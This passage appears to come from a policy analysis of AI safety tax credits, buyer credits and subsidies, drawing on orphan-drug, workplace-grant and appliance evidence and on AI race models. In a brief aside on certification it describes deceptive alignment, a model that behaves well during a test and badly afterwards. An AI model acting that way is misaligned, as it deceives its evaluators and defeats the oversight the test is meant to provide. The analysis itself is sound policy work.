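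Few frontier developers are likely to be in that position, because their budgets are growing fast. Anthropic's spending on computing power was rising about fourfold a year in 2026. If safety budgets grow even a fraction as fast, these companies will easily clear the floor. For them the proposal works as a plain volume credit, which produces between $0.54 and $1.75 of new spending per dollar at the elasticities in the table. Spending an extra dollar also costs them nothing later, since next year's total will be higher anyway. In that respect the rule is better than a moving average.

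The rule does most harm to developers whose spending is uneven, and a firm with 25 staff is more likely to have uneven spending than one with thousands. Suppose Minnow's safety budget grows slowly, from $1 million to $1.05 million, $1.10 million and $1.15 million. It would clear the floor each year and collect $825,000 over the three years. If it also pays $300,000 for a one-off outside audit of its model in the first of those years, its credit that year rises by $75,000. But the next year's $1.10 million falls short of the new $1.35 million baseline, so Minnow loses that year's entire $275,000 credit. The audit therefore costs Minnow $500,000, two-thirds more than it would have without the credit.

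The floor also fails to keep companies from cutting their safety spending. If Matrix halves its spending from $40 million to $20 million, it loses the credit for one year. The next year, it can spend $20 million and one dollar and collect $5 million, because the baseline covers only the previous twelve months. A three-year baseline would penalize the cut for longer, but it would also penalize Minnow for longer after its audit.

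The size of the credit is also unclear. If the $10 million were literally tax-exempt income, as Haykel describes it, Matrix would save only $2.1 million, and the 25 percent credit would be worth 5.25 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, new spending per dollar of lost revenue would hardly change, at about $0.51, but the total of new safety work would fall from $5.4 million to $1.1 million. The proposal uses the term "tax credit" throughout, so the wording is probably a slip, but legislators would have to specify whether it is a credit or an exemption.

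Paying 25 percent only on the increase over last year would end the windfall. Matrix would get $25,000 for its extra $100,000. But an extra dollar this year would take 25 cents off next year's credit. Matrix would keep only about 1.2 cents in interest, so the credit would give it almost no reason to spend the dollar. In 1989, GAO proposed a fixed baseline that grows with the economy, because a company cannot raise it by doing more research. Congress adopted a fixed baseline that year, tied to each company's sales, but GAO found that by 2005 about 71 percent of claimants had baselines so out of date that a backstop rule set them at half of current spending. In AI, a baseline fixed in one year could be out of date the next, and a new firm like Minnow wouldn't have one.

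### Moving spending across the year end

A baseline set by past spending gives companies a reason to shift spending between years. Suppose a developer is cutting its safety budget by a tenth each year, from $40 million to $36 million and then $32.4 million. Under the proposed rule it gets nothing. If it postpones $3 million of the second year's work by a few weeks, to January, it spends $33 million in the second year and $35.4 million in the third. Because the third year now exceeds the second, the developer collects $8.85 million even though it is still cutting its budget.

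The Treasury Department uses the term "bunching" for firms holding projects back until they have enough spending in one year to exceed the credit's baseline. Delay is worse for safety work than for most research. When a drug company postpones a study, its drug comes out later too, but an AI developer that postpones a round of testing to January may still release the model in November, before the testing is done.

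Large developers would find this easier. Matrix could move a computing job or a contract with outside testers by a month, but most of Minnow's safety spending is probably salaries for a few engineers, which it has to pay every month.

IRS rules already address several of these tricks. The IRS counts prepaid contract research in the year when the contractor does the work, so a company cannot pay in December for testing in March and claim the credit early. It also treats companies under common control as one taxpayer. Without that rule, Matrix could split its $40 million between two subsidiaries, with one spending $30 million and the other $10 million, and switch the amounts every year. One subsidiary would always show an increase, and the group would collect $7.5 million a year without increasing its total spending.

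A company that starts claiming a new category of cost also has to add that category to its baseline years. This rule matters most when a credit is new. Developers would gain by recording as little safety spending as possible in the year before a safety credit began, and the rule would make them use the same definition for that year and the first year of the credit. They would still need records of what they spent before anyone had defined safety spending. A safety credit could adopt all three rules, but none of them prevents a company from delaying the work by a month.

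### Immediate deduction and the price of safety

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act made all domestic AI research cheaper in 2025 by restoring immediate deduction. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to deduct research spending over five years, starting in the middle of the first year. Matrix could therefore deduct only $4 million of a $40 million research budget in the first year, which saved it $840,000 in tax. It can now deduct all $40 million and save $8.4 million. Most of the difference is timing, because under the old rule Matrix would have deducted the rest later. The Congressional Research Service estimated the cost of the delay at 1.8 percent, measured by the return a research project has to earn to be worth doing.

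A dollar of either safety or capability research now costs a profitable developer 79 cents after tax. If the lower price increases spending on both by the same proportion, a company that divides its research as Anthropic did in July 2026 would add about sixteen dollars of other research for every dollar of safety research.

The change made some safety work relatively more expensive. Companies could always deduct ordinary running costs, such as the salaries of staff who review flagged conversations, in the year they paid them. Between 2022 and 2024 they had to write off capability research slowly, which gave monitoring a small tax advantage. The 2025 act removed that advantage, and because it treats all software development as research, ordinary product work got the better terms too. Companies still have to write off research done outside the United States over fifteen years, as Compute Law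 Blog explains. A US developer with a safety team in London therefore pays more after tax for that team's work than it would for the same work in California.

Developers could also immediately deduct any research costs from 2022 to 2024 that they had not yet deducted. This caused no additional research in those years because the work was already done, although developers may have spent the tax savings on something new.

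The older research credit also slightly favors capability work. It excludes research done after commercial production begins and research that adapts an existing product to one customer's needs. A developer can probably claim for experiments on a new model before release, but not for much of the safety work that follows. Minnow's tests of how its adapted model behaves with one hospital's patients may fall under both exclusions.

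A credit for safety work alone would make that work cheaper relative to capability work. If developers had to accept a reduced credit in return for the full deduction, as they do with the research credit, a 25 percent safety credit would cut the cost of a dollar of safety work to about 59 cents, while a dollar of capability work without a credit would still cost 79 cents. Some of the new safety money might then come out of the capability budget. Such a shift is a disappointing result for a general research credit. The Treasury Department describes a study of tax returns from 1981 to 1991 in which companies increased the research they claimed for the credit much more than their total research. It was unclear whether they had really changed their projects or only relabelled them. With a safety credit, a real move from capability to safety would be a success even if total research did not grow.

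## Evidence from subsidies earmarked for one purpose

A general research credit makes all research cheaper, so it can show how strongly companies respond to a lower price but not whether they would move money to a purpose the government has chosen. Earmarked subsidies, which a company or household can use only for a named purpose, more closely resemble a safety credit. Governments have used them to encourage rare-disease drugs, safer workplace equipment and efficient home appliances. Arbel's proposals borrow from the drug credit and the appliance subsidies.

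### The credit for rare-disease drugs

Developing a drug costs roughly the same however many people have the disease, so companies have little reason to work on rare ones. In the decade before the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, they brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to the US market. The act gave them a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials for such drugs, and seven years of market exclusivity for each one approved, during which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease.

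At first, a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable, and hardly any did. In 1984 Congress replaced this test with a rule that fewer than 200,000 Americans have the disease. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin 2006) counted new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 rare diseases and for 148 others that were uncommon but above the limit. The second group indicates how trials would have grown without the act.

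For the rare diseases, companies started an average of 11 trials a year before 1984 and 72 a year afterwards, more than a sixfold increase. For the other group, the average rose from 19 to 70, less than fourfold. From this comparison, Yin estimates that the act increased new trials for rare diseases by 68 percent. The published figure is 69 percent, as quoted by the Pacific Research Institute (2017), a US think tank. The true effect may be smaller, because trials for rare diseases were already growing faster than the others before 1984.

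A 68 percent increase means that about 40 percent of the later trials would not have happened without the act. The 50 percent credit cut the tax price to 0.5, so the formula for additionality gives an elasticity of about 0.75. This works out to roughly 80 cents of new trials per dollar of credit. These estimates assume that every trial cost the same and that the credit alone caused the increase. With the same elasticity, about $7.7 million of Matrix's $40 million would be due to a 25 percent safety credit.

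The number of new trials for rare diseases was 182 percent higher in the first three years than it would otherwise have been, but the effect later fell by more than half. It faded most for diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, which included all but nine of the rare diseases. Yin concludes that companies had mostly revived drugs they had already shelved as unprofitable. The effect lasted better for the nine more common diseases, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant because the second group was so small.

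Companies also made common diseases look rare by defining small subgroups of patients. Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained rare-disease status for a treatment for late-stage Parkinson's disease, although Parkinson's as a whole is too common to qualify. Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a small group, doctors can prescribe it to anyone. Some of these subgroups were medically sensible, but doctors prescribed the drugs far more often than the size of the approved groups would explain. Yin estimates that at least 25 percent of the trials caused by the act were for artificial subgroups, and at least 10 percent were trials that companies would have run anyway under the broader disease name.

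In 2017 Congress halved the credit to 25 percent, which it expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Exclusivity stayed the same, so the cut might have shown the credit's own effect. At an elasticity of 0.75, trial spending should have fallen by about a quarter. BioCentury's *Not so bad* reported that drug developers and policy scholars expected little effect, because stronger incentives remained and companies could still charge high prices.

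*The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction* (Yang, 2022), a master's thesis, compared the number of drug candidates for rare and common cancers before and after the credit was cut. The number for rare cancers fell relative to the number for common cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was small and the period short, so the result does not rule out a substantial fall.

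### The allocation argument

According to Arbel, drug companies already had plenty of money, so the drug credit worked by changing where they spent the next dollar. A safety credit would do the same for AI developers, which are also rich but neglect safety.

Large drug companies did have plenty of money, but Yang cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that the credit amounted to only 0.3 percent of research spending in the early 1990s. Yang adds that small drug and biotechnology firms may have received a disproportionate share of the credit. For a small firm, a credit for half the cost of a trial could help with the financing problem that Arbel says was not the issue.

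The evidence on trials also does not show that companies moved money from one use to another. Yin counted trials, not budgets, and had to assume that companies did not pay for rare-disease trials by dropping trials in the comparison group. If they did, the 68 percent figure overstates the effect, because the credit reduced trials in the comparison group while increasing rare-disease trials. Arbel's account of how the credit worked therefore makes the best estimate of its effect less reliable.

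Arbel's example of neglect is OpenAI's safety team, which received 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20 percent. But such a large gap suggests that the company valued its other uses for the chips much more highly. Suppose a dollar of computing is worth $1 to a developer when spent on its next product and 50 cents when spent on safety research. A 25 percent credit raises the value of the safety research to 75 cents, so the developer still uses the chips for the product.

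This is also hard to reconcile with Arbel's claim that capability budgets are already full. If the next cluster of chips had no valuable use in capability research, the safety team would get it even without a credit.

The person who assigns the chips might not notice the credit, because it lowers the company's tax bill and affects research plans only if the finance department passes the saving on to the safety budget. Similarly, a 2018 GAO report cited by Yang found that some drug companies chose projects by disease area, not because of the act's incentives.

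### What drug companies got that AI developers would not

The 68 percent increase was a response to the whole package, including exclusivity. Yin leaves exclusivity out of the analysis because most of these drugs could be patented, and a patent gives broader protection. But *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that for half of the rare-disease drugs approved between 1985 and 1994, exclusivity outlasted all their patents. That period covers most of Yin's study.

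The two incentives also changed at nearly the same time, which makes their effects even harder to separate. The 200,000-patient rule made the credit easier to claim in 1984. Exclusivity originally covered only unpatented drugs, and Congress extended it to patented ones in 1985, according to the review *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*. Nobody can tell from these data how much the credit would have achieved without exclusivity.

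A similar reward for safety research would partly defeat its purpose, because the public gains most when every developer can use a new safety method. Arbel suggests letting developers patent such methods but requiring them to license the patents at modest rates. He would also give developers with good safety records priority in government purchasing. These ideas come closer to the drug package than a credit alone, but the Americans for Responsible Innovation credit includes neither.

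Drug trials are also much easier to verify. Officials can look up roughly how many people have a disease, and a company seeking rare-disease status must give the FDA data supporting a scientific rationale, as *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* explains. In 1984, a clearer rule replaced the old test of whether a drug would be unprofitable. Companies went from 16 new trials for rare diseases in 1983 to 38 in 1984, although the credit rate stayed the same, which suggests that a clear rule matters a lot. But the old test was closer to what Congress cared about.

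Even with a patient count as the test, companies drew the boundaries of diseases to suit themselves. Courts and regulators also disagreed about whether orphan drug exclusivity covered a whole disease or only the approved use. Congress limited it to the approved use in February 2026, according to *Oliver Twisted Again* (2026), a summary by the law firm Axinn. Safety spending has no equivalent of a patient count. Narotzki notes that Eyal and Arbel themselves contrast AI safety with drugs, which have clear regulatory endpoints.

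Drug companies also had a financial reason not to pretend that a very common disease was rare. They could not advertise a drug for uses that the FDA had not approved, so they would have lost more in sales than the credit was worth. Yin finds that artificial subgroups were most common for diseases just above the patient limit and less common for diseases with more patients. A developer that labelled a training run as safety work would face no such restriction, and could still sell the resulting model to everyone and advertise all its abilities.

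Yin suggests making companies repay some of the subsidy if sales outside the approved group pass a set level, but warns that this would discourage them from finding new uses for a drug. Similarly, if AI developers had to repay the credit whenever safety research improved a product, they would avoid the safety features that customers want.

The most important difference is that a successful drug earns money. A credit for half the cost makes a $100 million trial worthwhile if the company expects at least $50 million in profit from sales. If it expects only $5 million, it loses $45 million even with the credit. Yin (2008) concludes in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* that tax credits have less effect on innovation in markets with little revenue potential, because they lower costs but don't raise revenue.

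Much safety research resembles a drug for a very rare disease, because few customers will pay for it. A better way to detect that a model is deceiving its users may attract some customers, but preventing a catastrophe that would harm strangers attracts almost none. The drug evidence suggests that a credit for such work would lead developers to finish projects they had set aside, and that the effect would then fade. A credit would probably have a longer effect on work that customers will pay for, such as stopping a bank's chatbot from giving illegal advice, but developers have more reason to do that work without a credit.

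When a drug earns high revenue, the credit may pay for development that would have happened anyway. In the insurance claims that Bagley and colleagues analysed, rare-disease drugs rose from 7.3 percent of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995 to 2005 to 20.6 percent in 2006 to 2016. They doubt that the act still mainly produces drugs that companies would not otherwise develop. Americans claimed $2.3 billion of the credit in 2017, the year before the cut took effect, and nobody knows how much of that went to drugs that were profitable without it. If customers start to demand safer AI, a permanent safety credit could also end up paying for work that companies would do anyway.

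### Grants for safer workplaces

A machine guard prevents injuries but doesn't earn a factory any sales, so it is more like AI safety work than a drug is. Since 1999, the Ohio state agency that insures about two-thirds of the state's workers against injury has offered employers grants for safety equipment. Until 2009 it paid two to four dollars for every dollar the employer contributed, up to $40,000. In 2022 it was paying three dollars for every employer dollar, with the same limit, according to NFIB's *Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation Reopens Safety Intervention Grants* (2022).

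Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls*, studied 468 employers that bought equipment with these grants between 2003 and 2009. They compared injury claims from workers who used or otherwise benefited from the equipment in the two years before and the two years after installation. Claims were already falling by 11 percent a year, and they fell by a further 66 percent after adjustment for that trend. The cost of claims per worker fell by 81 percent.

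Small employers seem to have gained more. Claims fell by 80 percent at employers with fewer than 100 staff and by 53 percent at larger ones, although the margins of error overlap. The agency quadrupled its yearly grant budget partly because of the study, according to *Safety Intervention Grant Programs Can Be Effective in Preventing Workplace Injuries* (Robins, Naber and colleagues, 2023).

The study had no comparison group of employers without grants. For most of the period, employers could apply only after an injury that the equipment might have prevented, and workplaces often improve without help after an unusually bad year. Wurzelbacher and colleagues looked for a spike in claims just before the grants and found none. Claims from other workers at the same employers did not change significantly, which makes a general improvement at these firms a less likely explanation. Some of the gain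 may have come from the attention that agency consultants and regular reporting brought to safety, rather than from the equipment.

The results suggest that the equipment prevented injuries, but they don't show that the grants caused employers to buy it. An employer that had just paid for a serious accident might have bought the same machine guard with its own money. The drug studies, by contrast, measure new trials more directly than improvements in health. A safety credit would need evidence both that it increased safety work and that the work reduced harm.

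Ohio's terms are also far more generous than the proposed safety credit. To receive $40,000 from a 25 percent credit, Minnow would have to spend $160,000 on safety. At Ohio's three-to-one rate, it would put in $13,333 and the grant would cover the rest of a $53,333 project. That could pay for an outside team to attack its model, if one is available at that price. The study therefore provides little evidence of what a credit for a quarter of the cost would do.

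Grants like these require paperwork from small firms. In its guidance, the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation asks applicants for past injury data, detailed written answers and a budget page "without any corrections or erasures". But an agency consultant also visits the workplace, recommends ways to reduce hazards, and later confirms that the employer has installed the equipment. A government could copy this approach for AI developers that buy a known product or service, such as monitoring software or an outside test. It would be harder for research, because a consultant cannot tell from an office visit whether an experiment was worth running.

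Ohio's agency is the insurer that pays for the injuries, so it saves money when they become rarer and already keeps a record of every claim. No AI regulator has these advantages. When an AI system helps someone commit fraud, the victim may never learn which model was involved, and no single body covers the losses.

Even good claims data can miss the harms that matter most. The eight employers that bought ventilation equipment had higher claim costs afterwards, but Wurzelbacher and colleagues point out that air contaminants lead to few claims, so the data could hardly show a benefit. An AI grant program that measured success by reported incidents would have the same problem, favoring fixes for rude or inaccurate chatbots, which produce complaints every day, over work to prevent rare disasters.

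### Paying buyers instead

Arbel proposes a credit for buyers of certified AI, modelled on those for efficient appliances and cars. The credit would make safety a source of revenue, which it currently is not, because developers could attract customers by earning a certificate.

Many buyers of a subsidised product would have bought it anyway. Boomhower and Davis (2013), in *Free Riders and the High Cost of Energy-Efficiency Subsidies*, measured this in a Mexican program that paid about a million households to replace old appliances. The payment jumped at certain eligibility thresholds, so almost identical households just above and just below a threshold could get very different amounts. The difference in participation between the two groups shows how many households the extra money persuaded.

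At one threshold, the payment for an air conditioner rose from $110 to $170, but participation rose by only 21 percent. For every 100 households that would have taken part at the lower rate, the program's spending rose from $11,000 to $20,570. It paid an extra $9,570 to gain 21 households, or about $456 each. At the four main thresholds, more than 70 percent of participants would have taken part for the smaller payment. Boomhower and Davis also estimate that about a third would have replaced their appliances with no payment at all. Paying these households raised the cost of each unit of electricity saved by about 50 percent.

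US car subsidies had similar problems. Boomhower and Davis cite an estimate that about half of the buyers in the 2009 "Cash for Clunkers" program would have bought a car anyway, and many of the others only bought a few months earlier than they otherwise would have. Tax credits for the Toyota Prius in 2006 and 2007 had little or no effect on sales, because Toyota already had long waiting lists. A credit for certified AI would fail in the same way if the certified developers were short of chips and already selling all their computing power.

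With a 10 percent credit, the cost of each dollar of new certified sales depends on how many certified sales would have happened anyway.

| Certified sales that would have happened anyway | Cost per dollar of new certified sales |
|---|---|
| 33% | $0.15 |
| 70% | $0.33 |
| 90% | $1.00 |

If the largest developers all earned certificates on the first day, most of their existing customers would collect the credit without changing anything, and the cost would probably exceed the figure in the last row. A very strict standard would avoid that, but few products would qualify. Arbel proposes starting with basic requirements and updating them once or twice a year, which would at least stop developers from relying on an old certificate. Minnow would also have to be certified again after each update.

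Free riders are less of a problem for this credit than for the Mexican program, because the credit is mainly meant to change what developers make. A customer who would have bought from Matrix anyway still gives Matrix a reason to keep its certificate, since losing it would raise that customer's price from 90 cents to a dollar. The better test of the credit is how much extra safety work developers do for its total cost.

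If Matrix sells $2 billion of services a year to eligible customers, a 10 percent buyer credit would cost the government $200 million. The 25 percent credit on Matrix's $40 million safety budget would cost $10 million. To be equally good value, the buyer credit would have to produce about twenty times as much useful safety work.

That depends on how manufacturers respond, which the Mexican study did not measure. Arbel says that Korean appliance makers, Japanese car companies and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned their products to qualify for US energy incentives, but gives no figures for how much they changed or spent. Manufacturers' response is the part of the energy precedent that matters most for AI, but it has the weakest evidence.

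The certificate would also be harder to trust. A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, and the owner can check the bill. Arbel wants to certify, among other properties, resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. Such a model might behave well during the certification test and badly afterwards, so passing the test would prove little.

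Finally, the credit would make AI cheaper to use. The Mexican program paid each household to replace an appliance it already had, but Arbel's credit would pay for every token, the unit of text by which developers charge for their models. Customers would probably use more tokens. If a 10 percent credit led to 10 percent more use, harm per use would have to fall by about 9 percent to keep total harm from rising.

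## Subsidies when developers compete

The calculations so far assume that each developer sets its safety budget independently, but frontier developers watch one another closely. A subsidy to one developer changes what the others can expect to win, which affects how much risk they will accept to keep up. A credit can therefore make the industry less safe even if it raises safety spending at the company that receives it.

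*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. The model suits a frontier developer like Matrix but fits Minnow less well, because Minnow is not trying to build the most capable system.

### How the race works

A developer that spends X_p units of computing power on performance reaches a performance level of

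p = B × X_p^β

If it also spends X_s units on safety, its safety level is

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

A and B measure how efficiently the developer turns computing power into safety and performance. The exponents α and β set how quickly the returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer needs four times the computing power to get twice the result.

The remaining number, θ, describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is 1, doubling performance halves the safety level unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is negative, better-performing systems are easier to make safe. That might be true of self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that was not both capable and safe.

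Each developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, so a developer with a performance of 60 facing a rival with 40 wins 60 percent of the time. A developer's safety level is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so a level of 9 means nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. If two developers each have a 90 percent chance and the risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster, σ, is 81 percent.

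The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster. A disaster costs every developer an amount d, whoever caused it. If the prize counts as 1, a developer's expected payoff is

σ × (q + d) − d − its spending on computing power

The term q + d is the developer's stake in avoiding a disaster. Suppose the prize is $1 billion, a disaster costs each developer $500 million, and Matrix and its one rival each have a 50 percent chance of winning. Each has $1 billion at stake. If a subsidy raises Matrix's chance to 60 percent, Matrix has $1.1 billion at stake and its rival has $900 million. The subsidy therefore gives Matrix more reason to be careful and its rival less.

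Jensen and colleagues also analyzed a version in which only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Some of their results differ between the two versions.

### Cheaper computing power for everyone

The simplest subsidy is a discount on all computing power, whatever the developer uses it for. Suppose a developer responds by multiplying both its safety computing and its performance computing by c. Its safety level then changes by a factor of

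c^(α − θβ)

If θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, and the developer becomes less safe even though it spends more on safety. If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. With θ at 1.5, doubling both kinds of computing cuts the safety level by 16 percent, which raises a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster to nearly 12 percent. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 8.5 percent.

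Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds after identical developers have adjusted to the new price and to one another, even though developers need not raise both kinds of spending in proportion. Cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ exceeds α/β, and less likely if θ is below it.

Immediate deduction, which Congress restored in 2025, has a similar effect to this kind of discount because it cut the after-tax price of both safety and capability research. Whether it made AI safer depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained to be helpful. That suggests a mild trade-off, at least for the ordinary harmful answers that such training targets, but it is weak evidence about the dangers of much more capable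 systems.

### Helping the stronger or the weaker developer

A government could instead give a discount to only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favored one need not hurry and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. The result assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on how capable the winning system is. A developer that wanted more performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without rivals. The government would also be choosing which developer gets a monopoly.

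A modest discount can do harm. If the trade-off is steep, the subsidised developer spends part of the discount on performance and its safety falls, just as it would under a general discount. Its rival is now slightly behind. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* states in its summary that safety can be especially bad at this point, because a developer that is only slightly behind may give up safety to catch up.

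Competitors are rarely equally matched, so Jensen and colleagues also modeled a race in which one developer gets twice as much performance from the same computing power. They compared giving a half-price discount to the stronger developer, the weaker one, both or neither. When θ is low, both developers are willing to spend on safety. In that case it is better to give the discount to the weaker developer, because giving it to the stronger one increases its lead and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety.

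When the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, subsidising the weaker developer backfires. That developer still has a strong incentive to cut corners, because it gets less performance from each unit of computing power and safety is expensive. The subsidy also shrinks the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less room to be careful. A discount for the leader relieves that pressure. When the trade-off is very steep, the best policy is to subsidise nobody. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

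An experiment with human players offers some support for helping developers who are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose between a safe and an unsafe option in each round of a simplified race. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. But a subsidy that helps the trailing developer catch up also shrinks the leader's advantage, and the experiment provides no evidence that a close race is safe. Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe option after a round in which both had chosen it. Winners tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers.

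This argument applies far more to second-tier frontier developers than to small ones. Suppose Matrix and a rival each have a performance of 100 and Minnow has 1, which gives Minnow a 0.5 percent chance of winning. If a subsidy doubled Minnow's performance, its chance would rise to 1 percent, and each large developer would lose only a quarter of a percentage point, too little to change its plans. Fear of a faster race is therefore a weak reason to exclude Minnow from a safety subsidy, although subsidizing Minnow would not slow the race either.

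A tax credit can favor one competitor even when the same rules apply to all of them. If developers can use it only against tax they owe, a profitable frontier developer gets a discount that a loss-making rival does not. According to these results, this advantage could make the industry safer or less safe, depending on which developer is ahead and how steep the trade-off is.

Subsidising whichever developer cares most about safety does not always help. Jensen and colleagues tested this by letting developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If one thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the other. If they disagree only moderately, subsidising the more careful developer often makes things worse, because its competitor takes more risks to catch up. The careful developer would not do the same if the competitor received the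 money.

Jensen and colleagues also tried defining the careful developer as the one that would lose more in a disaster. With that definition, subsidising the less careful developer was safer under many assumptions.

All these results come from numerical calculation because the equations have no convenient general solution. Jensen and colleagues wrote a program that starts with a guess about each developer's spending, works out each one's best response to the others, and repeats until no developer would change its spending. To test a claim, they ran the program on a selection of parameter values, with more of them in the range they thought likely, and accepted the claim if it held every time. A combination they didn't try could contradict it. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior" and not as mathematical results. In the model, developers choose their spending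 only once, and none can enter or leave the race.

### Attaching conditions to the money

Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu later compared three policies that depend on what developers do. According to *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of that work, the government could pay an earmarked subsidy for safety research, pay a certification-based subsidy on all of a developer's spending after auditing its plans, or penalise developers that miss the required level of safety. All three promote safety better than a discount on computing power that developers can use as they like. Certification and penalties can be significantly more effective than the earmarked subsidy, both in the safety they produce and in cost.

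An invented example shows why. Two identical developers compete for a $1 billion prize, and a disaster would cost each of them $500 million. As before, α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, so the trade-off is steep. A is set so that, without any policy, each developer has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. The results below come from solving the 2023 model's equations with these numbers. Spending is per developer, in millions of dollars before any discount.

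| Policy | Safety | Performance | Chance of disaster | Public cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 40.5 | 19.0% | 0 |
| 25% off all computing | 55.1 | 51.6 | 19.5% | 26.7 |
| 25% off safety computing | 51.8 | 44.1 | 18.1% | 13.0 |
| 25% off all computing, if certified at 92% | 66.9 | 40.8 | 15.4% | 26.9 |
| Penalty for missing 92% | 48.5 | 33.0 | 15.4% | 0 |

The general discount raises safety spending by more than a third, but it also raises performance spending, so a disaster becomes slightly more likely. The earmarked subsidy lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Cheaper safety also makes speed less dangerous for developers, so they spend 9 percent more on performance, which offsets part of the reduction in risk.

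If developers could relabel all their performance work as safety work, the earmarked subsidy would turn into the general discount, and the risk would rise from 18.1 to 19.5 percent, which is worse than with no subsidy. If a tax authority fails to police the definition of safety spending, the subsidy could therefore increase risk as well as waste money, at least when the trade-off is steep.

Certification costs about the same as the general discount and lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points. A developer that cuts corners loses the discount on everything it buys, so it has a strong reason to reach the required safety level. The auditor judges how safe a developer will be after it receives the money. By contrast, a developer chosen for its good record might become less careful after the subsidy or provoke its rivals into taking more risks.

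In the example, the penalty achieves the same level of safety, and the public pays only for the audits. A $5 million fine would be enough to make both developers comply. Each would then have an expected payoff of $265 million, compared with $229 million under no policy, because both slow down and neither falls behind. *Roles for third parties* describes the race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which developers might welcome a heavy penalty if it also binds their competitors.

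The certification-based subsidy gives each developer an expected payoff of about $266 million, only slightly more than under the penalty. The developers compete away nearly all of the $26.9 million by spending more on performance, which requires more safety spending to reach the same standard. In effect, the government pays for a faster race with no improvement in safety. These amounts depend on the invented numbers, and with a low θ even the general discount would reduce the risk.

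### Audits and penalties in practice

Certification and penalties both depend on an auditor who can measure safety and wants to report it honestly. *Both eyes open* (2023) examines how a government could pay private regulators to check AI companies. A bounty for each unsafe company they catch gives regulators a reason to build good detection tools, but they earn nothing once companies behave safely. Alternatively, the government could pay every regulator in advance and take the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. Regulators then have a reason to keep looking when companies behave safely, and even a high-quality regulator risks losing its payment when companies are unsafe.

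Fines for actual harm have a different weakness, which is that they deter too little when developers underestimate the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the public about the risks, and that a regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Suppose a product might cause $1 billion of damage, and society puts the chance at 5 percent. The expected cost of a fine equal to the damage should then be $50 million. A developer that puts the chance at 1 percent expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases the product too readily. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator either approve a product or require a limited test, then decide on full release after seeing the test results.

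Penalties can also be too harsh. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) modelled a race in which teams decide each round whether to take safety precautions, and disaster is more likely the more often the winner has skipped them. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, rewards for safe behaviour and penalties for unsafe behaviour can both reduce risk, but only penalties can suppress too much innovation. A review of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), links this danger to short races, where penalising every unsafe developer can lower social welfare.

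### Safety spending and the speed of the race

Several race models from 2026 put more weight on speed than on safety budgets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline scenario, each uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent. These figures follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real risk.

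If a policy raised every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, developers would raise their research share to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 53.6 percent. With a common limit on research as well, it would fall to 4.1 percent. Developers would also race more if safety research became more productive. If each month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would drop to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but developers would speed up and bring it back to 66 percent.

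Gan imposes the higher safety share rather than modelling a subsidy, but a subsidy that raised the share would prompt the same response. The response is probably too strong in the model, because developers there earn nothing from customers during the race and so lose nothing by neglecting them, while real developers would lose revenue. But a safety credit does not change the commercial prize, and in most of Gan's calculations competition for that prize accounts for the largest part of the extra risk.

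The same reasoning applies to audits that set no limit on speed. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, such an accord can lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but it does not slow the race.

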